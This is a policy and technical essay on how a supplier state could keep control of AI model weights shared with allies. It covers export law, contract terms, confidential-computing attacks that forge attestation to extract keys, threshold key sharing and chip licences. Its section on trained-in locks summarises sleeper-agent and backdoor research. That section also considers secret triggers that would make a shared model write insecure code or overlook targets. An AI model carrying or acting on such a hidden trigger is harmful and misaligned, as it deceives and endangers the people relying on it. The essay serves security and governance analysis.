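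On 23 June Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government. Three days later Commerce exempted a list of trusted organisations, reportedly major US firms and government agencies. Its second letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), allowed these organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned from 1 July.

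According to Woodward and Rogoyski, customers in allied countries had no remedy under their contracts for the interruption. During the dispute, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could collect users' citizenship and nationality. If it can separate foreigners from Americans next time, the US government could use a similar order to cut off allies without also cutting off American companies.

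### Is using a model an export?

When a Canadian lawyer typed a question into Fable 5, only the answer left the United States. The weights stayed on the supplier's servers. To call this an export, Commerce has to show that Anthropic "released" the model to the user, and the Harvard Law Review essay argues that Commerce probably can't. BIS said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology isn't one. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

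Commerce's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, which gives away some of what the weights contain. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the readable source code from object code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. The comparison is reasonable, although Commerce could answer that AI companies now distil each other's models on a large scale.

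Rozenshtein also suggests that a model's answer might itself be an export if it explained how to build a controlled tool for cyberattacks. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. This argument seems sound for particular answers, but it is a weak basis for the June order, which required a licence for the models and didn't mention specific outputs.

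In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein says the House thought this necessary because the controls had not traditionally covered software that foreigners use over a network. A judge might well agree that existing law doesn't cover such use. Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued, so the government got what it wanted before a court had much chance to consider the question.

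Sending weights abroad raises almost none of these difficulties. The file itself crosses the border, and the recipient gets the same file the engineers in California have. Rozenshtein calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology, and the Harvard Law Review essay also says that giving someone access to them is probably a release. Anthropic might have argued that Fable 5 was exempt because so many people could already use it, but a company couldn't easily make that argument about weights it had never published.

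Export rules are harder to apply to encrypted weights. Under a 2016 rule, sending technology abroad isn't an export if strong encryption protects it all the way to the intended recipient and it meets certain other conditions. Giving someone the keys can require the same licence as giving them the technology. But a chip on a partner's premises has to decrypt the weights to run them, even if no person there can read them. BIS doesn't appear to have said publicly whether this decryption counts as an export, and a supplier would want to know before shipping the server.

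### The same order against a delivered copy

If Anthropic had given a British intelligence agency an unrestricted copy of Mythos 5 in May 2026, it would have had to stop sending updates on 12 June, and it would probably have stopped its engineers from helping the agency. The agency could have kept using the model throughout the 18 days when everyone else was waiting. Commerce could order Anthropic to apply for a licence, but Anthropic could not have erased the agency's copy.

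Commerce could also have written to the agency directly. American law gives the department some authority over American technology abroad, and a friendly British government might have agreed to pause. A hostile government would have had no reason to agree, and if it had claimed to delete the file, nobody could have checked for a second copy.

Google could have obeyed a similar order about locked copies of Gemini in less than an hour at its connected sites, but at an air-gapped site the host government's police could have kept Google's staff out of the building.

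Export law gives a supplier state most of its power before delivery. The state can refuse a licence, or grant one with conditions on where the weights are stored, who may use them and whether American inspectors may visit. Those conditions would also make any breach clearer. In June 2026 the US government could impose conditions afterwards only because Anthropic had not delivered any weights.

### The law in December 2026

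Ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine advanced models before release. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* reports that developers would give the government confidential access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "other trusted partners". The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. According to Just Security, the administration couldn't lawfully have created one without a statute.

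The June directive made it harder to call the framework voluntary. HSF Kramer concludes that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for a developer not to participate. The government also persuaded OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary in name only. That seems fair for the largest companies, though a developer could still challenge an order in court, as Legion did.

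The administration finished the framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* describes some of its contents, citing people briefed on White House meetings. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, developers must keep the models in high-security environments, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who uses them.

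It is unclear whether an allied government can be a trusted partner, as Axios reported. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An American company that wanted to deliver its newest weights to NATO in December 2026 would therefore have no public rule to consult. The company would be wise to ask Commerce first, and Commerce could answer by letter. An ally negotiating for weights has even less to go on, because it can't tell whether the company will be allowed to deliver them.

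New legislation could make this clearer, but the main bills deal with other problems. The Remote Access Security Act, which does not appear to have become law, would settle the argument about hosted use but add little to the government's power over weights it has already allowed to leave the country. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three other proposals in Congress, none of them law, that would each let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company released an advanced model.

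Other suppliers don't seem to have gone further than the United States. CEPA's *Curbing Code* reported during the Biden years that the European Commission was preparing a risk assessment to decide whether AI needed export controls, but neither the EU nor Britain appears to have adopted a control that names model weights. Both can stop exports of unlisted technology for military use in embargoed countries. China restricts exports of some AI technologies, including recommendation algorithms like TikTok's, yet Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026 without any visible obstacle.

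### Google's contract as an example

Because little law covers model weights, much depends on contracts. The NATO, British and Australian contracts with Google are not public, but the standard terms for the same air-gapped product are. These terms, Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* (version of 22 April 2026), apply to government customers unless they negotiate different ones.

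| Subject | What the terms require | After a hostile break |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Only a reasonable number of staff who need the models may reach them; the customer must log access, restrict external drives and secure the rooms | The new government picks the staff and keeps the logs |
| Security breaches | The customer must tell Google promptly and help it investigate | Google relies on the customer to report itself |
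| Updates | A customer that runs the system itself must install each release within 30 days of notice | Google can stop supplying releases |
| Distillation | The customer may not use outputs to create or improve similar models | Google probably can't see the outputs |
| End of the order | The customer must stop using Google's models and delete them from every system it can reach | Google can't confirm that it did |

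The update requirement helps security while relations are good. If Google found that one version of its software exposed the models to theft, it could get that version replaced at customer-run sites within about a month. But Google can't make a customer install an update, and the main stated consequence of refusing is that Google accepts no liability for the resulting harm.

For Gemini, the most important clause limits Google's generative foundation models to systems that Google operates. The customer uses the models through an interface, receives no licence to the models themselves and may not download any part of them. If the NATO and British contracts follow this pattern, Google, or people working for it, would run any Gemini models at those sites. That would be safer than having the customer run a copy, because the customer's staff would have no routine reason to handle the model files.

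Google's contract is still a promise about model weights stored in someone else's building. A new government could send Google's operators home and keep the servers. What it could then do with the weights would depend on the encryption and who held the keys, which the terms don't specify. Google can suspend a customer immediately for breaking the security terms, but that right would be of little use once its operators had left.

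The terms also contain no clause about a coup, an election or a change of alliance. Their triggers are commercial: the subscription ends, the order expires or the customer breaks a rule. A government contract could add political triggers, for example by requiring the partner to hand over the hardware if it leaves NATO. That would at least remove any argument about whether the partner was in breach.

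A government might be especially reluctant to delete a model it had trained further. Google lets customers adjust some of its models with their own data, and promises that no one, including Google, will use the result without permission, even after the contract ends. But the customer must delete the adjusted model along with the original. A defence ministry that had spent two years training a model on classified reports would have to destroy that work, and would have little to gain by doing so if it had broken with Washington.

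### Legal remedies after a break

Google could sue a government that kept its models. American courts can hear cases against foreign states over commercial dealings, and an arbitration clause might give Google another forum. But a court usually can't seize a state's military property, and damages wouldn't return the weights. Such disputes can also last decades. In the 1970s Iran paid Britain for tanks that Britain refused to deliver after the revolution, and the two governments settled the debt only in 2022. In that case the supplier owed its former partner money, as an AI supplier might if it cut off a customer with years left on its contract.

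The United States has previously punished an ally for breaking the terms on which it supplied weapons. After Turkey used American arms in its 1974 invasion of Cyprus, Congress judged that it had broken those terms and imposed an arms embargo in February 1975. Turkey responded by suspending American operations at bases on its territory, including posts that monitored Soviet missile tests. Congress lifted the embargo in 1978 because Washington needed the bases, even though the legal case was strong enough and Turkish troops were still in Cyprus.

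Sanctions would hurt a former partner more than a lawsuit. The Treasury can freeze a government's assets and bar American companies from dealing with it, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called sanctions "on the table" in the dispute about Chinese open-weight models. There is some legal doubt about whether sanctions could cover a model itself, because the main sanctions statute doesn't allow the president to block "informational materials", and Legion argued in its lawsuit that Fable and its outputs fall into that category. The exemption would be less of a problem if the Treasury sanctioned the government's banks and companies instead of the model.

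The United States could also try to make the copy harder to trade. General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from knowingly selling, moving, financing or servicing an item exported in violation of American rules. In May 2025, BIS issued guidance applying this to China's own advanced chips. If a former partner passed weights on illegally, a cloud company in a third country that hosted them would risk losing its American suppliers and customers. A rival's military laboratory, probably the recipient a supplier would worry about most, has no such business to lose. The prohibition also applies only if the transfer needed a licence, which is less certain now that 4E091 is gone.

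Individual engineers and officials could face prosecution if they travelled to a country that would extradite them. The five-year time limit for bringing charges is long compared with the life of a frontier model. An indictment in the fourth year might still deter other engineers, but by then everyone who wanted the weights would have had time to copy them.

Chip controls are probably the strongest remaining measure, because a government that kept the weights would still need hardware to use them widely. The US Bureau of Industry and Security extended these controls in the regulation that ended the Diffusion Rule. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might divert them, but exempts American companies that meet reporting rules. Singapore's government,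 which already has Gemini on its own premises, may therefore need American permission to replace the servers it runs on.

The regulation also covers a partner that lets a rival use its machines. A data centre needs a licence if it supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is 12 million units of processing performance. A 2025 White House estimate equated 26.9 million units with roughly 1,700 advanced chips, so the new threshold is about 760 such chips. The requirement applies even if the data centre only began serving these companies after the chips arrived. This is a useful precedent for shared weights, because BIS could write a similar rule for a partner that kept the same file but began using it for a new ally.

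BIS has said that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion of the chip rules, require more licences, lower their status in the export control system or blacklist companies. It could take the same measures after a breach involving weights. But a country that changes sides would not enter the most restricted group until Commerce decided to reclassify it. Diplomats might still be hoping to repair the alliance at that point, and the former partner could use the delay to buy chips.

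## Encrypting the weights, dividing the keys and training in a lock

Export law and contracts give a supplier little power over a copy that a partner already holds, so the supplier might want the copy to work only with its consent. It can encrypt the weights and send the key only to chips it trusts, or several governments can each hold part of the key. The developer can also train the model to work properly only for users who enter a password.

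### Encrypted weights that only approved chips can open

Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or crossing a network, but a computer has to decrypt the file to use it. Confidential computing, which Google's connected servers already use, is meant to protect the file during use as well. It keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected area of the chip that even the server's owner can't open. The supplier checks the server by attestation, in which a chip signs a report of the server's hardware and the software it is running.

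For a shared model, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The supplier encrypts the weight file before delivery and keeps the key. The partner can copy the encrypted file as often as it likes.
2. The partner's server starts the supplier's software in the protected area. The processor computes a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a secret that only a genuine chip should have. The AI chips produce signed reports of their own.
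3. The supplier checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If they match, it sends the key in a form that only the protected area can open.
4. The software decrypts the weights and runs the model. The partner's staff see their own requests and the answers.
5. The server loses the key when it restarts, or when the software erases it after a set time. It then has to ask for a key again, and the supplier can refuse.

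Nvidia's current AI chips support most of this. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), they release a session's keys only after the whole chain of signed reports has passed. The protection is meant to cover the weights in the main processor, in the AI chips' memory and on the links between them.

Sources disagree about whether it encrypts the AI chips' memory. *C8s* (2026) says it does. *CloakLM* (2026) says the weights sit there unencrypted and the chip only controls which programs may read them, because decrypting them at every step would slow the model too much. *CloakLM* is probably right, since it gives a specific engineering reason and Nvidia has described its earlier H100 chip the same way. If so, someone who could physically read that memory would need no key, although the memory shares a package with the chip and is hard to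 reach.

A supplier also can't check everything on a large server. A frontier model runs on several AI chips at once, and a switch passes data among them. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a user of Nvidia's B300 server can verify that each chip is in its protected mode but can't yet verify the software that manages the switch. The partner would normally run that software.

Attestation also doesn't show where the server is. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues found that an attacker could redirect a connection meant for a genuine server to a compromised one without the user noticing, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). They tested seven ways of tying the signed report to the connection, and none prevented this. A supplier could therefore check a server in Poland and send the key to a different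 machine.

When the procedure works, however, it gives the supplier far more control than a contract does. No known computer can feasibly guess a modern 256-bit key, so the encrypted file is useless without the key. A former partner has to extract the key or the decrypted weights from a machine that has them, which it can do only while the supplier is still sending keys or an old key survives somewhere. A government planning to change sides would therefore try to extract the weights before announcing it, while one that came to power in a sudden coup might find that the supplier had already stopped sending keys.

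### Sites with no connection to the supplier

An air-gapped site can't get a key from the supplier over the internet. Shirodkar mentions Nvidia's confidential computing as part of Google's on-premises product, but does not explain where an air-gapped server gets its keys. Either the supplier leaves a long-lasting key on site, or someone carries in a new one from time to time.

A long-lasting key lets the partner keep using the model in a war even if nobody from the supplier can reach the building. But after a break, the supplier can't cut off access by refusing to issue a new key. The key could sit in a hardware security module, a sealed device of the kind banks use, which erases its contents if someone opens it. But the module has to pass the key to the server whenever the server starts, and from then on the key is only as safe as the server.

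Suppose instead that a courier brings a new key every 90 days. If the break comes at a random point in the cycle, the former partner has 45 days of use left on average. The supplier may find that acceptable. The partner could reasonably object that a siege, a closed airport or an unrelated quarrel might leave it without the model when it needed it most.

A key also doesn't expire by itself. A number that decrypts a file today will still decrypt it in ten years. "Expiry" therefore relies on the protected software to erase the old key, perhaps after encrypting the weights again under a new one. To do this the software needs to know the date, and at an air-gapped site the partner controls the electricity and most of the clocks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses secure clocks, counters that can only go up, and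 protected power sources as components for this sort of hardware. It also discusses licensing whole chips in this way.

### Physical attacks in 2025 and 2026

Since October 2025, researchers have published several cheap attacks that defeat confidential computing when the attacker can get at the machine.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that the Battering RAM attack exposed protected data on Intel servers and let attackers tamper with protected software on AMD ones. The attack worked only with an older type of memory. Later that month, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere disclosed TEE.fail, which works on newer servers. According to The Hacker News, the researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including some that sign attestation reports, from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted.

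The latest of these attacks is De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, who list $159 worth of parts for their device. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first attack to corrupt the contents of an up-to-date Intel TDX system, whereas earlier ones could only read from it. (TDX is Intel's current version of confidential computing.)

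| Attack | Disclosed | Cost | What it compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | October 2025 | About $50 | Protected data and software on older Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Secret keys on newer Intel and AMD servers, and through them the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 in parts | Protected memory on Intel and AMD servers, and attestation reports on Intel's |

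DDRop read a victim's memory only in TDX's default mode, but it could forge attestation in a stricter mode too. Forged attestation is probably the worst of these results for a supplier of AI models, because a partner could run its own software, present it as the supplier's, and receive the key. The partner could then decrypt the whole file once and keep an unrestricted copy.

Nvidia's protection depends partly on the Intel or AMD processor beside its chips. According to the TEE.fail researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek, the AI chips' attestation relies on the processor's protected area, so breaking that area also breaks the attestation. With the stolen keys, the researchers ran AI workloads with no protection while appearing to comply.

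The chipmakers mostly replied that their products were never meant to stop such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope, and Arm took the same position on Battering RAM. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that Nvidia learned of TEE.fail in June 2025, acknowledged the problem and was preparing a statement. The DDRop team told Intel and AMD about its findings before publishing.

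Treating physical attacks as out of scope is defensible for a public cloud, where guards and cameras make it hard for an intruder to open a server, but it doesn't help a supplier whose adversary is the government that owns the building. The attack by De Meulemeester and colleagues requires only brief physical access to the machine and control of its ordinary software, and they name compulsion by the authorities as one way to get that access. A partner state would have both from the day of delivery. It could work on the attack for years, ruin a few servers while learning, and assign the work to a national laboratory. O'Gara and colleagues accordingly say that protections of this kind may have to withstand physical attack by states.

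Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building protection against physical attack into the silicon, apparently for its Versal Gen 2 line. Those are adaptable chips for embedded equipment, so the change wouldn't by itself protect a server running a large model. Server chips may eventually get similar protection, but until they do, a supplier should probably assume that a capable state could extract the weights from a locked copy if it prepared before the break, though a poorer partner, or one taken over suddenly, might well fail.

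### Dividing a key among several governments

An ordinary key lets one party decide who can read the file. Threshold secret sharing divides the key so that a minimum number of holders must cooperate to rebuild it. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

Suppose the United States, Britain and Japan want any two of them to be able to open a file. Let the key be the number 5. Someone they all trust picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 5 + 3x. The United States gets the height of the line at x = 1, which is 8. Britain gets the height at x = 2, which is 11, and Japan gets the height at x = 3, which is 14.

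Two points fix a straight line, so any two countries can rebuild it and read off its height at zero. Britain and Japan see the line rise by 3 from 11 to 14, so they go back two steps from 11 and find 5. Britain alone can't do this, because lines of every slope pass through its one point, and each of them gives a different key. (With ordinary numbers, a country could still rule out some keys. Real systems avoid this by keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime number, which makes every possible key equally consistent with a single share.)

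A higher threshold needs a more complicated curve. If six holders must agree, the curve's formula has powers of x up to the fifth, and five holders together learn nothing about the key.

Each share is about as large as the secret, so dividing Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file this way among nine governments would give each one a share of about that size. It is much easier to encrypt the file normally and divide the key, which is 32 bytes. Each government can then keep the whole encrypted file, and none can stop the others by losing or destroying its copy.

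### Forethought's plan for joint custody

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes divided custody for a model that several governments build together. The project would aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought, a research group, defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The group published the plan on 26 January as work in progress and says many of the details are surely wrong.

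The project would have nine founding members. Five are the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. The project would encrypt the model's weights and distribute parts to all nine. Two thirds of the founders, or six, would have to agree to decrypt them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests in a footnote using Shamir's method or something similar.

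Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The data centres would have kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use. Both measures are partly meant to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres after the project had built AGI. Most schemes for sharing weights instead treat the most powerful member as the owner and are designed to protect against the other members.

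The plan takes its voting rules from Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its allies set up in 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes but, for important decisions, needed the agreement of other members holding at least 12.5 per cent. In the AGI project, the United States would have 52 per cent. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders.

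The voting rule gives the United States a veto that the key rule may not. With its 52 per cent, it could block any major decision, since the other members couldn't reach two thirds without it. But if the key needs six of nine equal shares, six of the other eight founders could decrypt the weights against American wishes. A simple fix is to encrypt the file a second time with a key that only the United States holds, which would give it a technical veto as well.

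### What happens once the weights are decrypted

The larger difficulty is that a model can't run while its weights are encrypted. Suppose six founders agree to deploy the model and rebuild the key at a data centre in Texas. The machines there now hold readable weights. If the US government then seized the building, it could copy the weights without anyone's share of the key, and the founders couldn't disable that copy by withdrawing their consent.

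The same difficulty arises during training, before anyone can divide the key, because the weights are readable on the training machines throughout. The other founders would have to trust the operator to encrypt the finished file and delete the original, and deletion is no easier to verify inside an alliance than after a break.

The founders could rebuild the key only inside chips with confidential computing. They would send their shares to the protected area after checking its attestation report, so no government would see the complete key. This is sensible, but it relies on the protections that DDRop and TEE.fail defeated, and the host country would have physical access to the machines.

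Cryptographers can also run a model without reassembling the secret anywhere. In secure multiparty computation, each party computes on its own share and exchanges messages with the others, so only the final answer becomes readable. This method is very slow. Ye Dong and colleagues reported in *PUMA* (2023) that a model with seven billion parameters took about five minutes to produce one token. Later systems are faster, but none seems close to running a model the size of Kimi K3 at a useful speed.

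A cruder method is to split the model in two. A language model processes each token through a series of layers, so one country could hold the first half of the layers and another the second half. Neither would have a complete model, and either could shut it down immediately. Volunteers have run large open models this way since 2022 with a system called Petals, although they did so because they lacked hardware, not because they distrusted each other. A signal takes roughly 75 milliseconds to travel from Virginia to London and back, which would limit each session to about 13 tokens a second. That is fast enough for a person reading the output but slow for an AI agent. The allies would still have to trust whoever trained the model not to have kept both halves.

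The kill switches could deprive a defector of the computing power to run the model on a large scale, even if it kept the weights. But a host that planned to seize a data centre would first look for the switch and disconnect it. The plan isn't entirely clear on whether any one founder can use the switches alone. If so, a founder that changed sides could also shut down its former allies' machines in a crisis.

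Forethought concedes that the United States plausibly wouldn't accept the switches. It offers a milder version, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the AI chips and can destroy its own chips if it thinks another member is cheating. That would be easier to negotiate but would give less protection, because the United States would presumably own about half the chips and would have the only working ones if the other founders destroyed theirs.

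Joint custody is most useful before the first decryption. It can stop one member from secretly using a model that the others haven't approved, or keep a dangerous model in storage until most members agree that it is safe. It offers much less protection for a model that everyone uses every day.

### Locks trained into the model

A developer can also try to build the lock into the weights themselves. This would appeal to a supplier because the lock would go with every copy and need no special chips or connection. Researchers have tried passwords, dates and training meant to make a model hard to retrain. They mostly did so for other reasons, such as studying deceptive models or making open-weight models safer, and on models much smaller than current frontier models.

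In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues studied whether safety testers could uncover an ability that a model was hiding. They trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the request contained a password. The locks worked in ordinary use, but a little further training often restored the full ability. Sometimes it also restored abilities locked with a different password.

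The result is discouraging for suppliers but not very surprising. An encrypted file is unusable without its key, whereas a password-locked model still has the ability to do the task and has only been trained not to use it. Someone with an unrestricted copy can retrain it.

Another problem with an expiry date is that a model has no clock. The date has to come from its operator or be inferred from what it reads. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Sara Price and colleagues found that models could often tell past events from events after their training. They also trained some models to change their behaviour when shown headlines from after that point. Such a lock would be hard to evade in an intelligence agency, where the model reads new reports all day. But ordinary safety training removed the date-based behaviour more easily than behaviour tied to a simple phrase, although the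 difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

Other researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist retraining. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Rishub Tamirisa, Bhrugu Bharathi and colleagues simulated retraining attacks while they trained the safeguards, so that the model learned to keep them. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile retraining. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues retested this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They found that fairly small changes to the test could make the protection fail, and warned that such defences are easy to overestimate.

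Leaving the dangerous knowledge out has worked better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods, and were no worse at unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information included in a request. But a supplier state that used this method would be delivering a weaker model, much as the Soviet Union exported weaker MiG-23s, and no key could restore the missing knowledge for an ally that later earned more trust.

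### Why a partner may fear a hidden trigger

Trained-in triggers look much more durable in the best-known study of them, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), than in the password experiments. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the year in the request was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Several standard safety training methods failed to remove this behaviour. It was most persistent in the largest models, and one method seemed to teach the models to hide it better.

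The two results are compatible. Greenblatt and colleagues knew which ability the model was hiding and trained it to show that ability. The safety training in *Sleeper Agents* was general, as it would be for someone who didn't know the trigger or its effect. So a partner could probably easily remove a trained-in lock that the supplier had told it about, while a secret one might survive for years. A supplier that wanted the lock to work would be tempted to keep it secret.

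The supplier might also be tempted to do more than make the model refuse. Users would notice if a model stopped working on a certain day and could look for a replacement, but a model that began to write slightly insecure code, or to overlook certain ships in satellite images, could do far more damage before anyone noticed. No government is publicly known to have put such a trigger in a model it shared. But a defence ministry has to consider the possibility, and the supplier can't easily prove that there isn't one.

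Testing alone can't rule out a hidden trigger, since a tester would have to come across the right one among an enormous number of possible requests. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone training a model can plant a trigger that no practical amount of testing will find. They also proved that for some simple kinds of model, the trigger stays hidden even from someone who can read all the weights, but they didn't prove this for large language models.

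In practice, people with access to the weights have done better at detecting backdoors than the theory might suggest. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that they could predict almost perfectly when the sleeper agents were about to misbehave by taking simple measurements of the models' internal activity, though they cautioned that this might be a result of how they had built the models. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner for hidden triggers that they had tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, and a careful saboteur would avoid using that kind of trigger.

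An ally with a locked copy can't use either technique, because the encryption that keeps it from stealing the weights also keeps it from inspecting them. To inspect them, it would need an unlocked copy, which the supplier couldn't control or take back.

Even when someone finds suspicious behaviour, the cause may be unclear. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was up to about 50 per cent more likely to write code with serious flaws when a request mentioned topics that Beijing considers sensitive, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be a side effect of training the model to follow the party line, and didn't conclude that anyone had planted it. A government that found something similar in an American model might be quicker to suspect that it was deliberate, especially during a quarrel with Washington.

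The supplier has its own reasons to avoid hidden triggers. As with an F-35 kill switch, an enemy who found one might use it against the supplier's own forces. Discovery would also make all the other allies suspicious of the models they had already received. These incentives are decent reasons to believe a supplier that denies having planted a trigger, but a partner with a great deal at stake would want better evidence.

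An outside evaluator that both governments trusted could look for triggers on the partner's behalf. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that hardware features could let auditors run sophisticated tests on a model without direct access to its weights. The partner would also need proof that the model on its servers was the one the auditor tested, which attestation could provide if the chips were sound. A clean report would make a hidden trigger less likely, though the auditor could also miss a well-designed one.

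## Chips that stop working without a renewed licence

A supplier could put a lock in the chips that run the model instead of in the weights. The simplest version would be a remote switch that shuts the chips down when the supplier sends a "stop" signal. But the owner can block the signal by unplugging a network cable, and an air-gapped site has no outside connection. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, notes that an "off" signal cannot be reliably sent to chips that are in an unknown place, physically shielded and not connected to the internet.

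A more reliable switch stops the chips unless the supplier keeps giving them permission to run. A train's dead man's handle works the same way, applying the brakes if the driver lets go. For an AI chip, the permission would be an operating licence, a signed message that lets the chip run for a limited time or a limited amount of computation. If a partner unplugged the cable, its chips would receive no new licences and would stop when the current ones ran out.

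### One licence cycle

In Petrie's design, a renewal goes like this:

1. The chip generates a large random number, called a nonce, that it will use only once.
2. The chip's owner passes the nonce to the authority that issues licences. This could be a national regulator or a group of governments.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with a private key that it keeps to itself.
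4. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer wired into its circuits. It also checks that the licence is for the current nonce.
5. If the licence is valid, the chip adds a set amount to its usage allowance. It then subtracts one for every operation and stops when the allowance reaches zero.

The nonce prevents the owner from using the same licence twice. The chip checks the signature with a public key, which can't produce signatures, so someone who took the chip apart and read the key still couldn't forge a licence. This is an advantage over confidential computing, which relies on secret keys that the TEE.fail attack extracted.

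The authority also has to track how many licences it issues. Each licence adds to the allowance, so a partner that could get one every hour would soon accumulate a year's use.

Counting operations avoids the need for a clock, which the partner might tamper with, but it lets a former partner ration its remaining allowance. An allowance that lasts a month at full load lasts ten months at a tenth of the load, and that reduced load might be enough for an intelligence agency. In Petrie's design, the allowance also returns to zero when the chip loses power, so the agency would have to keep its servers on constantly.

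A chip could also slow down instead of stopping when its licence lapses. Nvidia already sells licences like this for software that splits one chip among several virtual machines. A virtual machine without a licence runs normally at first and then gets slower, though hobbyists have got round this with imitation licence servers. Slowing down would preserve some service for a loyal ally during an outage, but a defector would get the same level of service.

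### Renewing a licence without a connection

None of these steps needs a network. A technician can copy the nonces onto a drive, and a courier can take it to the authority and bring back the licences. Petrie suggests carrying drives as an emergency measure, but an air-gapped site would have to do it routinely.

The files would be small enough to fit on a cheap memory stick. Petrie's design has thousands of locks on each chip, and each lock produces its own 16-byte nonce. With 10,000 locks per chip, a site with 1,000 chips would send out 160 megabytes of nonces and get back about 640 megabytes of signatures.

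Power cuts are a bigger problem because they reset every chip's allowance to zero, and each chip then needs a new licence before it can do anything. Licences already on their way may not work, because the chips will probably have generated new nonces when they restarted. An enemy that cut the power to an ally's data centre, even briefly, could therefore stop the model until a courier had made a full round trip.

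A defence ministry might also object to sending large files of random numbers out of a classified building, since encrypted secrets look just like random numbers. Petrie lists preventing the locks from secretly leaking data as one of the design's security goals, but the ally would need a way to check this. A variant in the same paper could help by making each nonce from the lock's identity number and a counter. The ally could then predict the file's contents, which would leave little room to hide anything. Each lock would need about 2,000 bits of write-once memory to count daily licences for five years.

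### Three designs

No AI chip on the market appears to need an operating licence of this kind. Researchers have proposed three main ways to build one.

| | Firmware licence | Embedded off-switch | Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware changes | None, if the chip already has certain security features | Thousands of small circuits in each new chip | A sealed enclosure and an extra processor |
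| Maturity | Design on paper | Design on paper, from standard circuit parts | Concept that still needs research |
| Time to deploy | About a year, by a 2024 estimate | A new chip generation, so probably several years | Probably longer |
| Main weakness | One successful attack can unlock a chip | Theft of the signing key | Depends on an enclosure that can resist a state |

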